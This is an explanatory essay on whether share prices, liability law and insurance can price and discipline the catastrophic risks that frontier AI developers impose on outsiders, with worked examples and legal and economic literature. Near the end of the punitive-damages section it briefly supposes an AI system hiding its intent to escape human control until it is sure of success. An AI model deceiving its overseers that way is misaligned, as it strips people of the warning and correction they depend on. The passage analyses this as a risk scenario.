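# Whether capital markets can price and discipline externalized catastrophic AI risk

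## What would it mean for markets to price an AI catastrophe and to discipline the companies that risk it?

Companies raise money in capital markets by selling shares and bonds, which investors then trade. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, depend heavily on these markets. Some researchers fear that these systems could cause a disaster such as a crippling cyberattack, an engineered pandemic or, at worst, human extinction. Most of the victims would own no shares in the company responsible. Markets would price this danger if the prices of shares, bonds and insurance reflected it, and they would discipline AI developers if pressure from investors made those companies more careful.

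### What a share price counts

A share entitles its owner to part of whatever the company pays out in future, whether through dividends or by buying back its own shares. The share's price is what investors will pay today for those future payments. Investors discount later payments, meaning that they value them less than earlier ones. For example, an investor who requires a return of 10 percent a year will pay $100 now for $110 due in a year. The essay *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* uses the example of Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose share price reflects the discounted value of its future dividends. The discount rate depends in turn on the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation).

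Suppose investors expect a company to pay $10 per share every year, indefinitely, and require a 10 percent annual return. Each share is worth $10 divided by 0.10, or $100. Now suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance that one of the company's AI systems causes an accident that does $80 of damage per share, and that the company continues operating afterwards. The effect on the share price depends on who pays for the damage.

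| Case | Expected yearly payment | Required return | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident possible | $10.00 | 10% | $100 |
| Accident possible, company pays nothing | $10.00 | 10% | $100 |
| Company pays $20 of the $80 | $9.80 | 10% | $98 |
| Company pays all $80 | $9.20 | 10% | $92 |
| Company pays nothing, investors require more | $10.00 | 11% | $91 |

An investor who knew the exact odds of the accident would still pay $100 for the share if the company never had to pay for the damage. The damage lowers the share price only when it reduces payments to owners or raises the return investors demand. Investors might demand an extra return, called a risk premium, if such accidents tended to happen when their other investments were also falling, because diversifying would not then remove the risk. In this example, a risk premium of one percentage point would cost the owners slightly more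 than full liability would. Even then, the price would reflect only the danger to investors' own wealth, not the strangers' losses.

An externality is a cost that a company's activity imposes on outsiders and that the company does not pay. If the company pays $20 of the $80, the externality is the other $60, and the share trades $6 higher than it would if the owners bore the full $80.

Society's version of the sum looks much like the investor's. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture from May of that year, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh writes welfare as

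W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

where c_t is consumption at time t, u is the wellbeing people get from it, ρ is a discount rate, and S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. E marks an expected value, and the sum runs from now into the indefinite future. This too is a discounted stream with risk in it. But it counts everybody's consumption, while a share price counts payments to shareholders.

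### Pricing and discipline

Pricing a risk means that a security has a lower price, or must offer a higher return, because of that risk. Market discipline means that pressure from shareholders, lenders or insurers changes how much risk a company takes. Pricing may not lead to discipline, though people often assume that a lower share price will make managers more careful. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so if investors sell their shares because they dislike a risk the company is taking, the price can fall, but other shareholders can't outvote him.

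A company's conduct can also change before it has a public share price. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private but plans an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo to put near-term revenue first and to plan around six months instead of two years. One of his reasons was that a public company would face more scrutiny of its business metrics. The memo, as Constantin describes it, concerns revenue and is not evidence that OpenAI cut its safety work. It does show investors' expectations influencing a company's plans before its shares trade publicly, and because they pushed OpenAI towards sales, it also shows that discipline in the sense used here can make a company bolder as well as more careful.

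It is also hard to tell from a company's share price whether the market is disciplining it. If managers avoid a reckless decision because they expect it would make the share price plunge, the plunge never happens. The price could look the same if investors ignored the risk entirely.

Financial pressure has several ways of reaching managers:

- Investors who demand a higher return raise the company's cost of capital, so that it must give up more ownership or pay more interest for each dollar it raises.
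- Shareholders can vote against directors, or for resolutions that ask the company to change course.
- Executives whose pay comes largely in shares lose money when the share price falls.
- Banks and bondholders can charge more, write conditions into a loan, or decline to lend again.
- Insurers can raise their premiums, insist on safety measures, or refuse to cover harm from AI at all.

The cost of capital looks like the most promising of these for AI, because developers need so much outside money. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and is struggling to close a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But at that valuation, $20 billion buys about 1.6 percent of the company. If fear of a catastrophe cut the valuation by a tenth, OpenAI would have to sell about 1.8 percent instead. A difference of a fifth of a percentage point seems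 unlikely to change a safety decision. Investors would have more influence if they refused to fund the company at any price.

### Three sizes of disaster

How well any of this works depends on how large the disaster is, and the later sections keep three sizes apart.

The smallest is a loss the company can pay. An AI agent working for thousands of businesses might delete their records, and the businesses might sue for a few billion dollars. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026. A bill that size would hurt the company's owners, so they would have reason to think about the risk beforehand.

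A loss could also exceed the company's value. Suppose criminals used a model to help design a new pathogen. Leigh notes that COVID killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and a comparable bill would bankrupt any AI developer. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested, so the victims would bear the remaining losses.

The line between these two sizes depends on the company. Damage of $100 billion is twice the $50 billion at which investors valued Moonshot, a Chinese developer, in the autumn of 2026. It is about a twentieth of what Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was worth when its shares began trading that November. Market value is not cash, though, and it would probably drop just when the company needed to pay.

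The largest possible loss is one that ends the market itself. An AI system that escaped human control might kill everyone, or it might destroy the legal order that makes a share worth owning. Leigh argues that extinction differs in kind from an ordinary disaster because output recovers after a war or a depression but would not recover after extinction. In the formula above, S_t drops to zero and stays there. Leigh also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that included three differently worded questions about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. These opinions can't be checked against a track record, because nothing like this has ever happened, but the estimates are still far too high to ignore.

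### Which developers have a share price

Until 2026 the question had little practical importance, because stock market investors could buy into frontier AI only through companies with other large businesses. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have been public for years, but most of their market value comes from advertising, software, shopping and cloud computing.

That has changed quickly. The Chinese developers Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and MiniMax trade in Hong Kong, where the first six-month bans on early holders selling their shares expired in July (Chan, 2026, *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*). Elon Musk's xAI went public as part of SpaceX, which had recently merged with it when it raised $75 billion in June (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Anthropic followed on November 19. Its shares were offered at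 $83 and opened at $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) described it as the first big pure-play AI stock.

OpenAI is the largest developer that is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Moonshot aims to list in Hong Kong in early 2027 (Euronews, 2026, *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*), while its rival DeepSeek was still raising private money in October.

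There are now prices to study, and many of the people exposed to them are not professional investors. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of its offering for individual buyers (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Many other people become owners without deciding to, through funds that copy a stock index. Those funds had to buy SpaceX within ten trading days of its debut (Tech Times, 2026, *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq*).

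A discount for catastrophic risk is hard to detect, even in a publicly traded company's share price. The research firm New Constructs suggested in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, roughly a fourteenth of its value when trading opened. Morningstar, another research firm, valued SpaceX at $780 billion, less than half of what the offering implied. When careful analysts disagree this much about ordinary business prospects, a disaster discount of 2 percent, or even 10 percent, is too small to identify. Researchers therefore tend to use event studies, which test whether a share price moved more around a piece of news than the overall market would predict.

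### Two views of what markets can do

The optimistic view goes back to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices combine scattered knowledge that no single person or planner holds. Financial markets also reward people for contributing what they know. A trader who learns that an AI developer guards its models badly, and who expects an expensive accident, can borrow the company's shares, sell them, and buy them back more cheaply after the price falls. Those sales push the price down at once. A few well-informed traders with enough money can do this without persuading most investors or waiting for a regulator to notice the problem. The lower share price makes it more expensive for the reckless company to raise capital and reduces the value of its executives' shares, and its rivals can see what happened.

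This works only if the information becomes public. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, make sure it does. The plan is modeled on the commission's 2023 rule for reporting cyberattacks. The commission would explain which AI risks count as "material", and companies would promptly report AI incidents on the form they already use for major events. Their annual reports would have a standing section on AI strategy, governance, risk and dependencies, and the commission would take action against companies that mislead investors about their AI. The proposal would also reverse changes from 2012 that let large private companies avoid public reporting, which matters while OpenAI remains private. Strauss and colleagues present these measures as an underexplored way to discipline how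 companies deploy AI.

A weakness of disclosure rules is that they rely on the word "material". In US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. A danger that could bankrupt the company plainly qualifies, but one that would fall almost entirely on other people may not, however large it is. Better disclosure of risks to the company therefore does little to address the harm it might cause others.

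The pessimistic view starts from that gap. Leigh argues that companies and states capture much of the gain from a frontier technology but bear only a fraction of the loss, and that markets reward average gains well but are "less good at pricing losses in the tail", that is, rare and extreme ones. Leigh writes the problem as MSB(M) > MPB(M), meaning that at any level of effort M to reduce the danger, a little more effort does more good for society than for whoever pays for it. Because spending on capability brings private profit while spending on safety mostly benefits others, including competitors, a market left to itself spends too little on safety.

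The people affected by a small externality can sometimes resolve it by bargaining, as a noisy workshop and its neighbours might. Billions of people cannot bargain with an AI company this way, and those not yet born cannot bargain, sue or buy insurance at all. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones to indicate the sums involved. In some versions of Jones's model, spending 1 percent of GDP every year to reduce the existential risk from AI is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing, and in the main version the figure is above 8 percent. No shareholder has a comparable reason to pay. Governments are not a simple solution for Leigh either, because they also leave the expense to one another and voters seldom reward them for preventing disasters.

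Both views can be true of the same share. In the example of the $80 accident, traders who know the odds perfectly settle on $98 when the company pays a quarter of the damage, which leaves $6 of expected harm out of the price. More knowledge would not close that gap, but a court would if it made the company pay the full $80. For any accident the company could survive, the dispute is therefore about how much of the damage its owners bear. Extinction is different because the shareholders would also die. They would bear the loss in full, but the share price would not necessarily reflect it.

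## How much of a disaster's cost can reach the company's shareholders?

Two things limit what a disaster can cost a company's owners. The law may charge the company for only part of the harm, and limited liability means that the owners can't lose more than the company is worth. A simple formula combines the two limits:

owners' expected loss = p × min(qH, V)

Here p is the chance of the disaster, H is the harm in dollars, q is the share of that harm for which the company is legally liable, and V is the company's value. The term min(qH, V) is the smaller of the legal bill, qH, and the company's value. Shareholders can also lose money when customers leave or regulators step in, but the formula covers only the legal bill.

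### Three disasters at one company

Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, which is between the latest valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose also that the chance of disaster is 1 percent and the company is legally liable for half of the harm.

| Disaster | Harm | Legal bill | Owners lose | Owners' expected loss | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company can pay | $50 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion | $250 million | $500 million |
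| Larger than the company | $5 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $15 billion | $50 billion |
| Extinction | $3,400 trillion (US lives only) | None, as no courts remain | $1.5 trillion | $15 billion | $34 trillion |

In the smallest disaster, the owners bear half of the expected harm, and they would bear all of it if the company were fully liable. In the $5 trillion disaster, the company owes $2.5 trillion but is worth only $1.5 trillion, so the owners bear 30 percent of the harm. Full liability would not raise that share, because the victims would already have a claim on everything the company owned.

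Suppose a precaution costs $20 billion and removes the $5 trillion risk entirely. It is worth $50 billion to society but saves the owners only $15 billion. A company run for its shareholders would turn it down, and society would miss out on a net gain of $30 billion. The incentive is even weaker for measures that make a disaster smaller without making it less likely. An emergency system that cut the harm from $5 trillion to $3.5 trillion would be worth $15 billion to society but nothing to the owners, because a bill for half of $3.5 trillion would still wipe out the company's entire value.

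The formula needs a small adjustment for extinction, since nobody would be left to claim damages. The owners would still lose the company, so their financial loss is V. For the cost to everyone else, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies use to judge safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person. Multiplying by roughly 340 million Americans gives the $34 trillion in the table. That is more than 2,000 times the owners' expected loss, and it leaves out the rest of the world and everyone not yet born.

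Jones then asks how much of this a country should actually spend, since money may not buy much safety. In the simplest version of the model,

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of output to spend on reducing the risk and δ is the risk itself. The term η measures effectiveness: it is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The last term, v, is the value of a person's remaining life, which Jones puts at about 180 years of average consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the country should spend a little under 2 percent of its output. The full model gives 15.8 percent a year for a decade under Jones's main assumptions, and 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large.

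These results depend heavily on how well spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. If the risk is low and money does little to reduce it, the best amount to spend in Jones's model can be zero. The $10 million value of life may also not apply here, because it reflects what people will give up to avoid small risks to themselves and may not scale up to the death of everyone. But even large errors would not close the gap between society's loss and the owners'. Spending 1.8 percent of US output is about $500 billion a year, while the owners in the example would pay at most $15 billion, once, to remove the same risk. If Jones's value of life were ten times too high, society's expected loss would still be over 200 times the owners'.

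### Why the law charges less than the full harm

The examples set q at one half for convenience. The actual value depends on the kind of harm, and several features of the law lower it.

Victims first have to prove that the company caused their loss. If criminals released a pathogen after asking a model for help, the victims would need to show that the model's help made a difference, even though the criminals had also read textbooks and perhaps used a rival's model. In most American accident cases, they would also need to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. That usually requires them to name a precaution that would have prevented the harm, and simply not building the model is unlikely to count. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents that can still injure outsiders after everyone has taken reasonable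 care. If negligence is the only framework, the company pays nothing for those injuries.

Courts also don't compensate many real losses. If an AI-assisted cyberattack closed a port for a month, the port might recover the cost of its damaged equipment, but factories that stood idle waiting for parts generally could not recover their lost sales. American law rarely compensates purely financial losses caused by damage to someone else's property. When somebody dies, damages mostly reflect what the survivors lost, such as income and support, and often fall well short of the $10 million that regulators would use as the value of a life.

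A third gap concerns danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* considers whether people can sue to prevent a disaster, given that AI executives themselves warn of one. The lawyers' answer was "not so fast". A company that runs a 1 percent risk of disaster and avoids it therefore pays nothing. This weakens deterrence because a company that does cause a disaster can't pay the full bill, and the companies that avoid one never make up the difference. If the company responsible could pay in full, a 1 percent chance of a $5 trillion bill would deter as strongly as a certain bill of $50 billion.

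The last gap is misuse. When a customer commits a crime with a product, a court may hold the customer responsible rather than the maker. According to the essay *where we are headed part ii*, the United States has eliminated or severely limited lawsuits against companies that provide foundational technologies, such as railroads and electricity, over what others do with them, though the companies remain liable for their own misconduct. Another essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, adds that COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and cell phone towers all received waivers, and that software has mostly escaped liability without one. Its author fears that lawsuits could end the growth that software has brought. If AI received similar protection, q would be close to zero for the pathogen and cyberattack cases that worry people most.

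These gaps compound. If victims could prove their case for 70 percent of the harm and courts compensated 70 percent of that, q would already be down to 0.49.

### The law in late 2026

In the United States, q depends mainly on tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan explains that so little regulation applies to the most capable models before their release that tort law will largely govern them until that changes. He defends negligence, with qualifications, as the way for tort law to govern them.

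Courts have begun to treat chatbots as products, according to *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). That makes chatbot makers easier to sue than social media companies, which Section 230 shields from liability for what their users post. The law probably does not cover what a model itself writes. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI also faced a suit over attacks by its AI agents, which take actions on their own, and Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). A bipartisan group of US senators has pushed for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

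The sums AI companies have paid so far are small relative to their value. Anthropic paid authors and publishers $1.5 billion in the largest copyright settlement in history, which was less than a thousandth of the company's value when its shares began trading.

Product liability depends heavily on whether the company could foresee the danger. Punitive damages, which a court adds to punish the defendant, depend on whether the company knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. AI executives have given plaintiffs plenty of evidence on both points, and VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for less candor as a result. That would work against the disclosure rules that Strauss and colleagues want, because a company that reports its dangers honestly increases its legal costs.

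Most tort law is state law, so Congress could lower q across the country by overriding it. In 2025, federal politicians proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, supported the idea, arguing that conflicting state liability rules would burden smaller developers and that AI was too new for courts to rely on existing tort law. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil replied in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that the moratorium would remove emerging accountability and put nothing in its place. The law professor Zephyr Teachout is harsher in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), arguing that AI companies have announced they are building something capable of mass destruction and are now asking for exemptions from the laws that would apply to it.

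Anthropic's position is mixed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed legislation in November based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. All five aim to prevent harm, and none determines who pays for it afterwards. That depends more on whether federal law overrides state law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes any federal override unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own framework, and would leave states free to regulate areas such as consumer protection. But a draft Anthropic bill that leaked in the autumn would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than passing nothing.

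The European Union has gone further for injured people. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must apply it to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Victims have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts may presume the defect or the causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive also removes countries' option to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries.

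The EU's revised Product Liability Directive still leaves large gaps. Businesses can't use it to recover their own losses, and in many countries a producer can avoid liability by showing that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defense could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often don't understand why a model failed. In 2025 the European Commission also dropped a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

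### Companies that cannot pay

All these laws work on q. They do nothing about V, which is the subject of the economist Steven Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party is judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages that a court could award. Shavell showed that such a party takes too little care and engages in too much of the risky activity, because it treats every loss beyond its assets as if it were the same size. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of what it would be paying for is protection for other people. (Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy.)

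One of Shavell's more encouraging results is that a negligence rule can lead owners to buy a precaution they would decline under strict liability. Suppose that an $8 billion precaution would halve the chance of the $5 trillion disaster, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. That is worth $25 billion to society. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was, so the precaution saves the owners 0.5 percent of $1.5 trillion, or $7.5 billion. They decline because it costs more than that. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution has behaved reasonably and owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The precaution then saves the owners their full expected loss of $15 billion, so they buy it.

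Negligence liability can give a company a reason to be careful even when it could not pay for the disaster. But a court must be able to determine, perhaps years later, what reasonable care required, which is hard when the company knows far more about its models than any judge does.

Limited liability also makes a share resemble a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price. If the market price rises above that fixed price, the holder gains, and if it doesn't, the holder can let the option expire. Similarly, shareholders keep whatever is left after the company pays its debts, but don't have to cover the shortfall if it can't pay them. A wider spread of outcomes therefore helps shareholders, because they receive all of the extra gains but bear only some of the extra losses.

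Suppose the $1.5 trillion company can release a model before finishing its tests. Ninety-nine times out of a hundred, this adds $30 billion to its value. The other time, it causes the $5 trillion disaster, and the victims receive the whole company as compensation. On average the owners gain $14.7 billion, so owners who understood these odds perfectly would want the company to go ahead. The victims lose an average of $35 billion after compensation, so the early release makes society $20.3 billion worse off.

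Without limited liability, shareholders would also have to pay the remaining $1 trillion of the legal bill themselves. Their average gain from the release would shrink to $4.7 billion, but it would still be positive because the bill covers only half of the harm. The release would be a bad bet for them only if the bill covered more than about 60 percent of the harm and they had to pay the whole bill.

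The recent rise in valuations has reduced the judgment-proof problem. Once the harm exceeds V/q, where V is the company's value, any further harm costs the owners nothing. If q is one half, that threshold is twice the company's value.

| Company | Approximate value | Harm at which the cap binds | Most its owners would pay to remove a 1% risk of $5 trillion in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | $50 billion | $100 billion | $500 million |
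| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $12.5 billion |
| Anthropic | $2 trillion | $4 trillion | $20 billion |

Anthropic's owners would just break even on the $20 billion precaution that the owners of the $1.5 trillion company refused. Moonshot's owners would not come close to breaking even. On this measure, the same danger is worse at a small developer than at a large one, because the small one has less to lose. I would not rely too heavily on this comparison.

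A large company can place its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, and V is then the subsidiary's value.

### Should shareholders pay more than they invested?

If the cap causes the trouble, lawmakers could remove it. Legal scholars argued about this long before AI companies existed.

The classic defense of the cap is *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985), by Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel. They argued that with unlimited liability, shareholders would have to watch both the managers and each other closely, because rich shareholders would end up paying what poor ones could not. A share would be worth different amounts to different people, so a single market price would be hard to sustain. Diversifying would become dangerous, because each additional company in a portfolio could ruin the investor. Easterbrook and Fischel accepted that limited liability encourages some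 excessive risk-taking. A bank can charge a risky borrower more interest, but accident victims never agreed to bear the company's risk and had no chance to charge for it.

Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman built on that concession in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). They proposed keeping limited liability for debts to lenders and suppliers but abolishing it for injuries. Each shareholder would owe a part of the unpaid damages proportional to their shares, and nobody would have to cover another shareholder who couldn't pay. This answers much of the case for limited liability, because other shareholders' wealth would no longer matter. In the example, the unpaid bill is $1 trillion, two thirds of the company's value, so an investor with $15,000 of shares would lose them and owe another $10,000. That would hurt most investors but not ruin them. American bank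 shareholders once faced a similar extra bill when their bank failed.

Joseph Grundfest replied in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992) that investors would get around the rule through the capital markets. People whom American courts can't reach, or who have no assets to seize, would buy the shares. Investors who wanted the profits without the liability could then buy derivatives from them, which are contracts that pay whatever the shares pay. The discount in the share price would reflect the cost of these arrangements, which might be small, instead of the expected harm.

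Hansmann and Kraakman disputed how complete the evasion would be, and the law could also cover some of the derivatives. Grundfest's objection still seems strong for AI companies, because their shares trade worldwide and a court would have to collect $1 trillion from millions of holders in the aftermath of a disaster. The proposal might work better against founders and large funds, which are easier to find and own much of the stock.

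### Evidence from polluting factories

The best evidence on whether the cap changes behavior comes from toxic waste cleanup. The US Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites, even after the sites have closed. The bills can exceed the polluter's assets. For example, the government claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from Asarco, but both companies filed for bankruptcy and the government recovered only a fraction of the money.

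Many polluting plants belong to subsidiaries. Before 1998, whether a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary depended on where the plant was. Appeals courts in some regions made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere made it pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance through fraud. That year, the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* rejected the broader tests. This gave parents in the regions that had used them protection that parents elsewhere mostly had already.

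Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this change as a natural experiment. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, and the plants were split about evenly between the two groups of regions. They compared plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemicals, so that a change at one company or in the use of one chemical would not distort the result. In the five years after the ruling, the newly protected plants put 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the others.

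Output and employment at the plants hardly changed, but the plants made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes that would reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. The effect was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts, as Shavell's theory predicts. It was also stronger when the parent was a public company, and it came from companies whose executives' pay rewarded volatility. Investors priced the liability too. Akey and Appel found that shares in the most exposed parents gained about 1 percent around the time of the oral arguments, when the law looked likely to move the cost onto somebody else.

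The 5 to 9 percent effect is modest, and most of these plants' pollution evidently did not depend on the parent's liability. But other waste rules remained in force throughout, and frontier AI has far fewer such rules. The study also concerns parent companies, which control their subsidiaries, whereas ordinary shareholders have much less say over what a company does. Removing their protection from liability might therefore change less.

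### Charging for catastrophe in smaller cases

Weil proposes a way to increase what a company owes after a disaster without changing limited liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that AI companies impose risks on others. Weil was disagreeing with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued in the legal publication Lawfare that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, partly because one careless AI company can weaken its competitors' reasons to be careful.

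Weil's longer 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, addresses harm too large for anyone to pay for or insure. Courts can't collect damages for that harm after it happens, so Weil proposes that they charge for the risk beforehand, through punitive damages in smaller cases. If an AI system does limited damage in a way that could easily have been far worse, the punitive damages would reflect the catastrophe the company risked.

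In the $5 trillion example, society's expected loss is $50 billion, of which the owners bear $15 billion. Suppose the same carelessness also creates a 10 percent chance of a warning accident that does $1 billion of damage. To charge the owners for the remaining $35 billion, a court would need to award $350 billion in punitive damages if the warning accident happened. The company could pay this and survive. A $20 billion precaution that prevented both accidents would then save the owners $50 billion, the same as its value to society, so they would buy it.

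The approach works because warning accidents are more common than catastrophes, so the company can pay in more possible futures. But charging for a 1 percent risk of extinction this way would take an award of about $340 trillion, and the company has only $1.5 trillion. The threat could therefore cost its owners at most a 10 percent chance of losing everything, which is an expected loss of $150 billion. That is ten times their expected loss from extinction itself, but less than half a percent of society's expected loss.

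American law is an obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 350 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that courts applying existing doctrine mechanically would probably not treat AI development as abnormally dangerous, a classification that would trigger strict liability. Legislation could change some of these rules but could not override a constitutional limit.

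Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If one jury put the risk at 1 percent and another at 0.1 percent, the first would award about ten times as much. An article in Reason raises a related worry about AI liability in general, that mistaken verdicts could make insurance impossible to get, and that the richest companies could cover themselves while their smaller competitors could not. This has one advantage for the judgment-proof problem, since the smaller companies are the least able to pay for a disaster. A better objection is that the scheme charges companies for risks to strangers but gives them no credit for benefits to strangers, such as cheaper medical research, and so could discourage models that do more good than harm.

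The most serious problem with the proposal is that it depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe. For cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, such warnings seem fairly likely, since criminals will probably cause smaller disasters before they manage a very large one. But an AI system that meant to escape human control might behave well until it was confident of succeeding. In that case, there would be no earlier accident to sue over, and the company's shareholders would never pay damages.

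## What can prices say about a disaster that nobody would survive to be paid for?

Investors in an AI company would lose everything if humanity went extinct, so in principle they should pay less for its shares if they think that is possible. But share prices usually come to reflect a danger because a few traders notice it early and make money when everyone else catches up, and nobody can make money that way from a disaster that leaves no survivors.

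### Why the usual trade fails

Imagine a contract that pays $1 million on the day humanity dies out. It would be worthless even to a buyer who was sure that day was coming, because the buyer would be dead when the money arrived. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show how this follows from the standard formula for the price of an asset that pays out once:

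price = E[M × Y]

Y is the payment, M is how much investors value an extra dollar in the future where they receive it, and E again marks an expected value. M is higher in futures where people are poorer and need the money more. In a future with nobody alive, M is zero, so that future adds nothing to the price, whatever Y would have been.

Short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back at a lower price, has the same problem. The trader profits only if other investors learn of the danger while there is still time to spend the money. If an AI system killed everyone without warning, the shares might hold their price until the last day, and the trader would have paid borrowing fees for years. Even a trader certain that everyone would die in 2030 could profit by 2028 only if enough other investors had become alarmed by then.

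### Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who fear AI give up on this problem too quickly. In a 2024 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Effective Altruists and finance theory*, he asked why so few effective altruists bet against the stock market. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many worry about AI. Cowen listed ten answers he considered weak, including that nobody knows when the world will end and that money is useless once it does. He also thought it was embarrassing for effective altruists that market prices didn't support their predictions.

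Cowen recommends put options. A put is the right to sell something at a fixed price, so it becomes valuable when the market price falls far below the fixed one. The buyer can lose only the cost of the option, and can collect as soon as other investors panic, which might happen well before anybody dies. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that pay only in a severe crash, and keeping the rest of one's money in shares.

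Whether this is a good deal depends on how the disaster unfolds. Suppose an option costs $3 and pays $100 if the stock market halves within a year, and that such crashes happen in 2 percent of years for reasons unrelated to AI. The seller makes $1 on average for taking the risk. Suppose also that a buyer sees an additional 1 percent chance of extinction from AI each year, and expects half of such disasters to begin with a crash that leaves time to collect. The option then pays $2.50 on average, which is still less than it costs. With a 3 percent chance of extinction each year, or 26 percent over a decade, the average payment is $3.50 and the option is a bargain. A nervous buyer might want it in either case as insurance, which is how Cowen describes it.

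The people Cowen was addressing mostly expect an economic boom before any disaster. The journalist Tom Chivers replied that AI will probably boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against shares a terrible idea, and that it might kill everyone, which would make the bet pointless. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly advised him to buy shares, for instance in the chipmaker Nvidia. They believe that AI will become extremely powerful, and an investor who believes that wants to own it. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing that their portfolios look so much like those of AI optimists.

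The resemblance also has a mathematical explanation. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), an excerpt from an essay in the newsletter Model Thinking, considers an investor who can hold a bond, an AI share and a non-AI share. The best mix depends on the returns of the three and on how the shares move together, but not on how heavily the investor discounts the future. Somebody who expects to die soon should therefore save less, but split those savings in the same way as before.

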